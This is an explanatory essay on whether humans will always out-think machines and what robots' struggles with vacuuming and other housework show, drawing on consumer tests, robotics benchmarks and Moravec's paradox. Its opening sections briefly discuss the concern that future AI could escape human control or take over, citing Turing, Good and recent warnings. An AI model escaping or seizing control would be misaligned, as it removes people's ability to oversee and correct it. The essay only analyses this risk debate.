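# Whether humans will always out-think machines, and what the failures of today's robots show

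## What exactly is being claimed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do what people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or finding a way through a cluttered room. People have disagreed about how far such machines could go for as long as computers have existed. Some experts hold that humans will always out-think them. Another common reassurance is that today's robots cannot even vacuum a carpet, so they are nothing to worry about.

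People often make both claims together, but the claim about thinking is about the ultimate limit of machine ability, while the carpet remark is about what we can infer about the future from a failure today. A person can accept one and reject the other. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, believes that machines can match human intelligence, but he still treats the poor state of today's machines as a reason not to be afraid.

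### Terms and a short history

Human-level AI is a machine that does nearly every kind of intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A superintelligence is a machine that is far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is neither, because it can only play chess. The long-run concern is that future AI more capable than people could escape human control or cause a catastrophe.

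These definitions cover thinking but not moving, so a system with no body could count as a superintelligence. Vacuuming a carpet takes some thought, but mostly it takes seeing where the chair legs are and steering a heavy object around them. Machines are currently much better at the thinking. Kai Olav Ellefsen, a roboticist at the University of Oslo, acknowledges in Digi.no's *Fem grunner til at det ikke finnes virkelig intelligente roboter* (2026) that chatbots solve hard exam questions and carry out large programming jobs, while robots struggle with tasks that require no intelligence. Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* likewise says that virtually all the visible progress has been in work that can happen inside a computer.

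The idea that machines might overtake people is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing (1951), the British mathematician who helped found computer science, imagined a machine without hands or feet that would learn English through a typewriter keyboard and play chess and Go. He knew that many people saw the limits of existing machinery as a strong argument against such a machine. He supposed for the sake of argument that it could exist, and concluded that machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. In a paper that History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates to 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good (1966) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines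 is one of those activities, it could design even better machines. Good called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument reached a mass audience in December 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", as the BBC reported in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Within days the news agency AFP asked other experts and found them divided. Ingham and Mollard (2014), in *Artificial intelligence*, quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected machine intelligence to surpass biological intelligence eventually and saw the transition as a risk to human existence. They also quoted Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert in Paris, who objected that Hawking had no data to support the warning. The dispute was still going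 in September 2026, when Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, responded to several employees of the AI company Anthropic who had said that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within years. Newport answered that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether one is possible.

### Three readings of "always"

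"Humans will always out-think machines" can mean at least three things, and different evidence would overturn each of them.

At its strongest, the claim that humans will always out-think machines means that no machine can ever equal a human mind. Dick Ahlstrom, science editor of the *Irish Times*, came close to this in *Stephen Hawking's warning on end of the human race is wrong*. He called computers "inherently stupid", reserved creativity for the human mind, and pointed out that a chess-playing machine cannot do a calculator's job. He put the highest level of ability that machines could ever reach below the human level. One working human-level AI would refute him, but decades of failure to build one would not prove him right, because the next attempt might succeed. To establish the claim, its defenders would need an argument that covers every machine anyone could ever build.

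People may also disagree about whether the claim has been refuted. In *Why artificial intelligence isn't a threat to humankind* (2015), Tony Prescott, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Sheffield, noted that there was no agreement on how to tell when a machine had surpassed unaided human intelligence. He considered Lovelace 2.0, a test of creativity proposed by Mark Riedl at Georgia Tech. A judge sets arbitrary requirements, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat, and the machine passes if its story meets them. Prescott liked the aim but thought the test measured problem solving, which not everyone would call creativity. His objection is fair, but a defender of human uniqueness who names no test in advance can reject every test once a machine has passed it, and the claim is then no longer a forecast.

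A weaker version of the claim is that machines may equal people but cannot go far beyond them. *It's not Intelligence* (2016), a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, suggests that human brains may already be fast enough to be close to a natural optimum, and proposes that engineers build a robot that runs a million times faster than a cheetah before returning to the brain. The post adds that invention depends on more than cleverness. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection because they had studied tropical wildlife and read Malthus, and a quicker mind without that preparation might have got nowhere.

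The cheetah also appears in an argument on the other side. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a sceptical talk, begins with the premises behind the worry, one of which is that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Idle Words explains that someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster, yet a motorcycle does, and evolution had no direct path to the motorcycle. The two cheetah arguments are compatible. The motorcycle shows that evolution's best product need not be the physical limit, but it is only a few times faster than the cheetah, nowhere near a million. A superintelligence would refute the weaker version of the claim, but a machine slightly better than the best humans would not, so anyone who holds that version should say how much better counts as "far beyond".

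Prescott himself makes a different claim. He argues that people will always use improved AI to improve themselves, so a hostile AI would have to outwit humans together with whatever loyal AI they command, "a combination that will best either on their own". His example is chess. Programs had long since overtaken grandmasters, but in 2015 he described teams of humans and computers as the best players in the world. His argument doesn't address whether machine intelligence has a ceiling. It even allows that machines will out-think every unaided person, although people quote it as proof of human superiority.

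To test this claim, researchers would compare a machine working alone with the same machine working alongside a person, over many kinds of task and with equal time for both. If the person added nothing, or made the results worse, the claim would fail for those tasks. Even if the team won every time, Prescott's reassurance would also require the loyal AI to be roughly as capable as the hostile one. Chess results for a person and a machine playing against that machine's equal provide little evidence of how a person with a weak assistant would do against a much stronger machine.

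### The argument behind the carpet remark

The carpet wording has no traceable author, but similar wordings do. They are all versions of what can be called the argument from present limits: because machines fail at some task today, a feared future ability is impossible, distant or not worth preparing for. The carpet version is as follows.

1. Today's robots cannot properly vacuum a carpet, which almost any adult can do.
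2. A machine capable enough to threaten humanity would be able to vacuum a carpet.
3. Therefore nobody needs to worry about such a machine.

Lines 1 and 2 support the conclusion that no robot today is the threatening kind of machine. People who hold the long-run concern can agree, since they worry about machines that do not exist yet. Reaching line 3 requires a further premise, which speakers seldom state. Which premise they need depends on whether they mean that the feared machine is impossible, far off, or not dangerous.

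Calling it "impossible" requires the premise that machines will never do what they cannot do now. Hardly anyone defends this premise openly, and the history of engineering is full of counterexamples. Brooks's essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014) describes one. Winged aircraft had existed for more than a century before engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got one to land on a branch like a bird. Brooks uses the story to show how slow progress can be, which it does, but it also shows that engineers can succeed after a long period of failure.

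Most of the well-known examples claim only that machines that can out-think humans are far off. In Big Think's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Fear a Robot Apocalypse*, the physicist Lawrence Krauss explained why he worried less than his friends did, saying he had just been told that "you can't even get robots to fold laundry". This example supports only his view of the near term. In the same remarks, he sees no obstacle to computers becoming conscious in some sense, and allows that the highest forms of consciousness on the planet may one day not be purely biological.

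Krauss (2015) also made a separate, numerical argument for delay in *What, Me Worry?*. He estimated that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts with the electronics of the day, while a brain runs on about 10 watts, a difference of a factor of 10<sup>12</sup>. Computing per watt was doubling about every three years, and 2<sup>40</sup> is roughly 10<sup>12</sup>, so closing the gap would take 40 doublings, or some 120 years. The arithmetic is right, but it estimates when a computer will match the brain's capacity at the brain's power consumption, which is a narrower question than when human-level AI will arrive. A machine that did a capable person's intellectual work would be human-level AI even if it used the output of a power station.

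Brooks gave the best-known statement of the "far off" view in a 2018 interview with the writer Martin Ford. "We don't have anything anywhere near as good as an insect", he said, so he was not afraid of superintelligence "showing up anytime soon". Ford also asked about household robots, including one that fetches a beer. Brooks recalled that his co-founder had been talking about that robot for 28 years. He complained that everyone was saying robots would take over the world, yet "we can't even answer the question of when one will ...". He did say that AGI was achievable, and guessed that it had an even chance of existing by 2200.

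Unlike most people who use this kind of example, Brooks gives a reason for arguing from the present to the future. He says a technology takes about 30 years to get from laboratory demonstration to practical product. He points to the car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and some three decades later he told Ford that mass-produced self-driving cars were still not about to arrive. The rule comes from machines that have to cope with accidents in the physical world, and whether it also holds for software that only thinks is a separate question. Brooks has remained doubtful about robots. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*, reports that he calls Elon Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking", which is also a judgement about robots' bodies. An article from the World Economic Forum (2018) likewise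 draws a conclusion about danger from the limits of robots' bodies. It describes the difficulty of building human-like hands and a sense of touch, then advises readers that they can "stand down from any fear of a robot uprising in the near future".

If the conclusion is "not dangerous", dates matter less and the missing premise has to be about how machines could do harm. Brooks's 2014 essay says a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, a deep understanding of humans, and dexterous hands "and/or other tools" that could out-manipulate people. Today's robots are clumsy, but that is much less reassuring if other tools will do, because a program that can send messages, spend money or break into computers already has some. Brooks told Ford that security was the big risk, though he expected the attackers to be humans, not a self-aware AI.

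In *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, the computer scientist Roger Schank (2015) also concluded that machines are harmless, but by a different argument. He reasoned that people would first use a truly capable mobile machine as a household servant, that nobody could build one, and that nobody would have reason to make it want to form a union with other robots. His conclusion depends on the premise that computers will not rebel because they lack human needs. Robots' inability to do housework is not evidence for or against that premise.

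A weakness of line 2 of the argument is that it treats moving as a by-product of thinking. Turing's imagined machine could not have vacuumed anything, yet he expected its kind to take control. The Roomba, by contrast, moves well with little thought. As Brooks describes it, the robot finds its way around rearranged furniture, avoids falling down stairs, and circles over a dirty patch until its sensors no longer pick up the rattle of grit, without knowing that people or houses exist. If a machine can clean a floor with so little understanding, then cleaning floors is a poor measure of how well machines think. Line 1 is also doubtful. When Ford asked Brooks when there would be a robot that could "do more than move around and vacuum floors", he was treating vacuuming as a chore that robots could already do.

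## Can today's robots vacuum a carpet and do other housework?

Ford's assumption that robots already vacuum is easy to defend. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) says that a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. People who say that robots cannot vacuum a carpet may still be right about some jobs. A disc-shaped robot can clean an open stretch of carpet, though less deeply than a person with an ordinary vacuum cleaner, and it needs human help in a home full of cables, rugs and stairs. No general-purpose robot can yet clean a whole house on its own.

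### Cleaning an open carpet

Consumer NZ, New Zealand's consumer organisation, tests robot vacuums by sprinkling sand evenly over a section of carpet, leaving the robot to clean it, and converting the weight of the sand it collects into a score (*How we test robot vacuum cleaners*, 2026). Robots average 26 on carpet, according to Wall's *Should I buy a robot vacuum cleaner for my carpets?* (2026). The best robot scores 49, well below the average for vacuums that a person pushes, which is 66 for stick models and 68 for corded ones. The best stick vacuum scores 89 and the best corded vacuum 93.

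The same robots average 90 on hard floors, so poor navigation cannot be the main reason for their low carpet scores. Wall's explanation is mechanical. A vacuum has to agitate the carpet fibres to loosen the dirt and then suck it up. A robot also has to drive itself forward, and designers who fit all this into one small battery-powered machine must compromise on cleaning.

Other laboratories also find that standard vacuums clean carpet better than robots do. The British consumer organisation Which? tests robots with crushed cereal and cat hair. Its *Best robot vacuum cleaners 2026* (Sayers, 2026) reports that even the best robots cannot match a standard vacuum on carpet, and that only a handful did a decent job of removing food debris from it. In the United States, Consumer Reports applies 75 grams of flour to a test carpet, runs the robot for three minutes and weighs what it has picked up.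 It also finds upright and canister vacuums better at deep cleaning. The Australian organisation CHOICE gave one low-rated robot 82% for removing dirt from a hard floor and 5% for removing it from carpet.

The best machines do much better than that. Vacuum Wars, a review site that buys its test machines at retail, has compared more than 205 robots. According to *The Best Robot Vacuums of 2026* (2026), the site's top-ranked model removed 93% of the sand embedded in a carpet. Vacuum Wars also reports that another recent model, the Eufy Omni S2, removed 87%, compared with 61% for its predecessor. These percentages aren't comparable with Consumer NZ's top score of 49, because Consumer NZ converts weights into a score and the two laboratories run different tests.

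Human-pushed vacuum cleaners also vary a great deal. According to Which?'s *How we test vacuum cleaners*, the top-rated ones pick up around eight times more dirt than the worst, and a one-star machine leaves most of the dirt behind. Robots can therefore vacuum a carpet, but most clean it less deeply than a decent ordinary vacuum does. CHOICE recommends them for top-up cleans between more thorough ones, and notes that an owner can schedule the robot more often to compensate.

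### Clutter, cables and stairs

An open carpet in a laboratory lacks most of what makes a home hard for a robot to vacuum. For its navigation test, Which? furnishes a small living room with a lamp base, a trailing wire, a rug and a side table. Testers scatter lentils and film the robot to see how much of the floor it covers. They also test whether it can climb a 10-millimetre step, which they raise by 2 millimetres at a time. Sayers reports that the best robots climb just over 20 millimetres and the worst barely more than 10. The leading model at Vacuum Wars crossed a 57-millimetre threshold, enough for a raised door sill but not for a staircase.

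Robots also differ widely in how well they avoid objects. The technology site CNET ran 24 of them through a course with six obstacles and measured how much debris they picked up. Only nine avoided at least three obstacles and collected 40% or more of the debris, according to Techwalla's *How Robot Vacuums Are Tested*. The Eufy Omni S2, by contrast, avoided every object in Vacuum Wars' standard and harder tests.

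Owners still have to do some of the work. Consumer Reports tells them to move clothes, toys and other objects off the floor before running the robot. Wall warns that rug tassels often wrap around the brushes, that robots remove even less dirt from high-pile carpet than from ordinary carpet, and that models with a wet mop can leave a thick carpet damp. Sayers writes that in a particularly cluttered home, the owner may spend more time freeing the robot than it spends cleaning. A homeowner with stairs still needs a stick vacuum too, according to TechRadar's *I test vacuums for a living* (2026). Manufacturers are developing robots that climb stairs, and Galaxus' *These are the best robot hoovers on the market* describes prototypes that Eufy, Mova and Dreame showed at a Berlin trade fair.

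Brooks sets a more demanding standard. The robot must be able to get around almost any home in the United States, despite steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He wrote in mid-2026 that no laboratory had demonstrated such a robot. He was also unimpressed by videos of humanoid robots doing chores, saying the "homes" in them are movie sets with wide, clear walkways and no people around.

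### Chores that need hands

A robot vacuum never has to pick anything up, but most other housework consists of picking things up. The most systematic survey of how well robots do this is *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. Rivière and Denain defined concrete tasks, looked for the best robot of any shape at each one, and rated the evidence on a five-step scale. The lowest rating, "early research stage", means that robots have shown only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means that they have shown individual skills under severe constraints, and "validated in lab" means that they have shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability in controlled settings. None of the six household tasks reached the two highest ratings, which are for pilot and full commercial deployment.

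| Chore | Rating, February 2026 | What robots had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | Folded T-shirts and shorts with 95% success, and harder items such as jeans with 75% | Commercial use on the full range of clothes |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Put objects away and made beds, including in unfamiliar homes | Dependable success at the first try |
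| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loaded a dishwasher, wiped surfaces, cleaned a greasy pan | One robot that does the whole job |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Carried a bag out of a building, using the lift | Taking the bag out of an indoor bin and closing it |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Poured from a watering can, partly onto leaves and floor | Success with new plants or in new places |
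| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Cooked meat, made a sandwich | Whole recipes, and learning new ones from a few demonstrations |

How well robots handle laundry depends on the exact task. A robot from the company DYNA folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. DYNA's machines then folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months. But towels and napkins are flat and nearly identical, unlike a family's washing. Folding is also only one part of the chore. Fung (2026), who teaches robotics at Cardiff Metropolitan University, writes in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* that no robot can yet reliably carry the basket to the machine, sort the clothes, take them out, hang them up, fold them and iron them.

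Rivière and Denain found that household robots are roughly two to ten times slower than people, and slower still on some items. One robot took about twenty times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt. They do not think speed is the main obstacle, since a robot that needs half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner's time.

Rivière and Denain consider transfer more important. Transfer is a robot's ability to do a learned task with new objects or in a new place without retraining. Someone who buys new pans or moves the sofa will not want to train the robot again. Laundry and tidying are the two chores with good evidence of transfer. The American company Physical Intelligence trained a tidying model on data from around 104 homes and then ran it in new homes, and a later model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Transfer was essentially untested for the other four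 chores. Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume it unless a demonstration explicitly shows it, so most promotional videos don't justify broad conclusions.

### Faster progress than a roboticist expected

The ratings are from February 2026, and the field moves quickly. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for humanoid robots, which he called the Humanoid Olympic Games, ranging from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt. He expected the hardest to take a year to a year and a half. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months, with a robot that washed windows, spread peanut butter and used a dog-waste bag.

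The method surprised Holson as well. A person remotely guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, engineers train a model on the recordings, and the robot then does the task by itself. Holson had thought a robot would need to sense force to turn a key or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robot had only cameras, including one near the fingers that showed the knife bending and the bread squashing.

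The robot did not complete these challenges every time, and Rivière and Denain put its average reliability across them at about 52%. The company had collected less than nine hours of training data for most of the tasks. When the robot demonstrated using a key, it lined the key up without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards generality seems to require about ten times more data. Still, he cut his estimate of the wait for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

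In September 2026 Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published results from trials in 30 homes where its robots had received no training. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. They succeeded in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A version that had not first learned from Figure's large dataset of human behaviour succeeded in 9%. Since Figure kept the other training conditions the same, this is good evidence that broad data about human behaviour helps a robot to work in new places.

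This result weakens Brooks's complaint about movie sets, because the homes were new to the robots. But it does not meet his standard, since making a bed in an unfamiliar bedroom does not show that a robot can get up the stairs and past the toys in almost any house. A robot that fails 44% of the time would also need a person nearby.

### Tests in simulation

Researchers can run far more trials with simulated robots than would be practical with real ones, but the results depend heavily on how long and how realistic the tasks are. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, says AI is still at an early stage of moving into physical spaces. Bug.hr's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka* reports the survey's finding that leading systems succeed at almost 90% of the tasks in RLBench, a simpler simulation. The best result on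 BEHAVIOR-1K, a more realistic collection of 1,000 household activities, is 12.4%.

That second number led to headlines such as "Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate" (Ticong, 2026). But BEHAVIOR-1K is a simulation, so the figure measures how well software controls a virtual robot through a long chore, not how often humanoids fail in people's kitchens. It is hard to compare with a company's 56% on three selected chores in real homes because the two tests cover different tasks, and neither gives an average for housework in general.

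In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put nine general-purpose language models, which their developers had not built for robotics, in control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model wrote code to direct the body, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, then attempted the tasks in rooms with new layouts and lighting. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

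Success varied widely by task. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and Astra also excelled at a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt. With ten attempts at each task, those four tasks could account for about 40 of its 61 successes. None of the models put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed a total of five dishes in the rack. The models had persistent trouble with grasping. Whenever one moved a box onto a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers.

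Some failures may come from the software that connects the model to the robot's body. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With controls that let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes. A poor score can therefore improve quickly without a better model.

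Longer jobs remain much harder. Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark whose first results came out on 28 November 2026, simulates complete workflows in places such as cafés, shops and laboratories. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, completed 46 of 80 separate short tasks. It finished 5 of 16 whole workflows when it controlled free-floating grippers with no body. None of the nine models finished a whole workflow when they controlled a simulated robot with a torso and two arms.

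### Why a factory result does not carry over to a home

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model had worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle required. It succeeded 96% of the time in what the company calls a pilot, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026).

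Success rates on household tasks were lower in July, when Google DeepMind (2026) introduced the previous version and showed a humanoid walking to a table and picking up a watering can on request. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the company's own results, including 45.7% for picking things up from the floor, 44% for tying a trash bag and 32% for a task with a dustpan. The robot unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. Infobae reports that the November model improved success rates by 30% to 100%, depending on the task. Even a 100% improvement on the dustpan task would raise its success rate to only 64%.

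A factory robot can do one job in one place, so engineers can train it for that job and adapt the place to it. Apptronik, which built the robot for the Mercedes-Benz trial, said a few weeks of additional training greatly improved its performance. For a ten-month pilot in South Carolina, in which a Figure humanoid moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding, BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's wireless coverage, according to Market Business News. Warehouse robots also work under controlled conditions. Rivière and Denain report reliability above 99% for commercial picking robots, but Amazon's Vulcan, one of the most capable, works in a zone without people and calls for human help when it cannot handle an item.

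People don't usually rebuild their homes to suit robots, and small differences in a home can matter. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, engineers at Fauna Robotics taught a robot to walk on almost every surface, but it had trouble just walking across one rough, high-friction carpet. The engineers went back to the office and bought a lot of carpets.

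### Where people do the work

Some robots that appear to do housework have a person at the controls. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, told the news agency AFP that most of the humanoids people see either have a remote operator or follow very specific paths and do very specific chores. The Straits Times' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* reports that a person standing off to the side was steering Neo, a humanoid that the company 1X launched in October 2025 as ready for the home.

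1X acknowledges that it will still use people to help operate its $20,000 robot, Neo. The robot will come with basic autonomy, and buyers can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated chores, Market Business News reports, which means that a stranger may see inside the home. Loki Robotics, whose wheeled robot cleaned campuses and offices for more than six months, likewise told Rivière and Denain that many unusual situations required a remote operator.

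A video of a remote-controlled robot is good evidence of what its hardware can do, but not of what it can do on its own. In 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a public event, apparently with hired operators controlling them. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) concludes that the hardware was good enough to tend bar but the software was not.

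### What a success rate means over a year

Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* observes that a robot that can do a task once is much easier to build than one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years. For example, suppose a chore has ten steps, the robot gets each step right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. To finish the chore 95% of the time, the robot would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

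The same calculation helps explain the gap in Robots' Last Exam. Completing 46 of 80 short tasks is a success rate of 57.5%. A workflow of five steps, each as difficult as those tasks, would succeed only about 6% of the time.

A robot is much more likely to finish a chore if it can retry failed steps. If it notices each mistake and can retry the step once with the same 95% chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and it finishes the ten-step chore about 97.5% of the time. A robot can refold a badly folded towel, but it often can't retry a cooking step, because overcooking can't be undone.

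Even a robot with a high success rate fails sometimes, and its owner has to deal with the failures. A robot that runs three times a week, or 156 times a year, fails about three times a year at 98% reliability. At the 56% that Figure measured in unfamiliar homes, it would fail about 69 times. Three failures a year are a minor nuisance when a vacuum gets a cable around its brush, but more serious when a robot is carrying glass or hot oil. Laurente-Ticong reports that when Artificial Analysis gave its simulated humanoid a breakable dish, seven of the models broke it at least once, despite being told it was fragile.

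## Why is housework harder for machines than mathematics?

Engineers have had more success with machines that prove theorems than with machines that pick up socks, even though most adults can pick up a sock and very few can prove a new theorem. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In a passage from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, reprinted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he wrote that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

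### Moravec's explanation

Researchers were surprised to find that reasoning was easier for machines than handling objects. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) recounts that computers could prove geometry theorems and solve calculus problems by 1965. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. By 1991, Moravec's university had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but machines that could find and move the pieces were still complicated and unreliable.

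Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became very good at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In *Mind Children* he called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought", which he said works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. People therefore move superbly but reason rather badly, and they overlook their skill at moving because everyone has it.

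He also compared the nerve circuits of the retina with computer vision programs that did similar work, and estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to match one retina and ten trillion to match a whole brain. He judged the average computer of 1991 to be a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving. He expected hardware to close the gap in less than fifty years.

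A single high-end graphics card now exceeds ten trillion calculations a second, but no robot can tidy a house as well as a ten-year-old. If Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed was even roughly right, computing power was only part of the problem. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) acknowledged that the continued lack of mobile robots to help around the house was the one big failure of his near-term forecasts.

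### Is the paradox a selection effect?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in AI as Normal Technology that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A proper test would take a broad sample of tasks and compare how hard each one is for people and for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring the brightness of an image. Many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script. Researchers mostly discuss the tasks on which people and machines differ, because those that are easy for both are boring and those that are hard for both look hopeless.

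The paradox could arise simply from leaving out the tasks that people and machines both find easy or both find hard. Suppose 100 tasks are divided equally among the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Knowing how hard a task is for people then doesn't help predict how hard it is for machines. If we remove the 50 tasks on which people and machines agree, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other, so the correlation is perfectly negative. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) makes a more modest claim than the popular version of the paradox, that human difficulty is at best weakly correlated with machine difficulty.

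Narayanan also notes that computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on many examples, suddenly made computers much better at recognising objects around 2012. The main scientific ideas dated from before Moravec's book, but researchers had not yet run them on graphics processors. Narayanan concludes that people who take comfort from the difficulty of robotics could be wrong in the same way.

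Housework is still hard for robots, but his criticism means that "easy for people" is a poor explanation of why they fail at it. The reasons have to come from the work itself.

### Picking up a sock

A robot that has to pick a sock off a carpet and vacuum the spot underneath must first see the sock. A sock can crumple in countless ways, whereas a wooden block can only rest on one of six sides. Its colour in the camera image also changes with the light. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018), Brooks explains that human vision corrects for shadows effortlessly, while the raw pixels of a red object may not be red. Vision software has improved enormously since then, and a current model will usually label the sock correctly, but the robot must also locate the edge of the fabric and detect any cable beneath it.

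Planning housework is easier for machines than doing it. A language model can immediately produce a plan for a robot to pick up a sock, drop it in the laundry basket and then vacuum. Holson told Scientific American that ordering the steps of making tea is easy, and that the real challenge is picking up the teapot and filling it.

A robot picking up a sock from a carpet will miss it if its fingers close slightly too high, and will grab carpet as well if they close too low. This is hard mostly because engineers have limited data and the robot has a limited sense of touch.

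### Too few recordings of movement

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but little of that text describes the movements housework requires. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) explains that nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words. A robot instead needs recordings that combine camera footage with its motor movements.

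In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need around 100,000 years to read or view the material that trains a large model of language and images. For example, reading 12 trillion words at 240 words a minute without stopping would take 50 billion minutes, or about 95,000 years. By comparison, the largest reported set of recordings from remotely guided robots amounted to about one year and had taken slightly less than a year to collect. At that rate, Goldberg wrote, robots would have as much data as ChatGPT in 100,000 years.

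The comparison shows how large the gap is, but it is a poor forecast. It assumes that nobody will collect data any faster. If the total doubled every year, it would pass 100,000 years' worth after 17 doublings, since 2<sup>17</sup> is 131,072. It also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model, and nobody knows whether it does. Physical Intelligence taught a robot to turn a sock inside out with about eight hours of new data, because its model had already learned from a wide range of other robot tasks. A standard vision-language model without that background failed every task after the same additional training.

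Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually, but he says in *Robots are not ready to steal our jobs* that the breakthrough people expect from humanoids will not happen within ten years.

Videos of people are more plentiful than robot recordings. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, some of it showing people cooking or folding laundry. But a flat image does not give the exact position of each finger in space, and software cannot yet recover it precisely enough to train robots. Goldberg would rather have robots do narrow jobs and save the data they produce. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. People step in when its machines drop something, which happens a few times an hour. Sorting packages is still very different from picking up socks, so Goldberg's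 plan depends on robots moving gradually from one skill to similar ones.

### Touch, and Brooks's case against learning from video

A person picking up a sock can feel when the fabric is between their fingers. MIT CSAIL quotes the roboticist Pulkit Agrawal as saying that manipulation happens "through forces", whereas engineers traditionally programmed robots with positions in space. Socks are particularly difficult for robots' existing sensors. According to *LightTact* (Lin, Huo and colleagues, 2026), most touch sensors detect contact by how much a surface deforms, so they can miss a light touch against very soft material.

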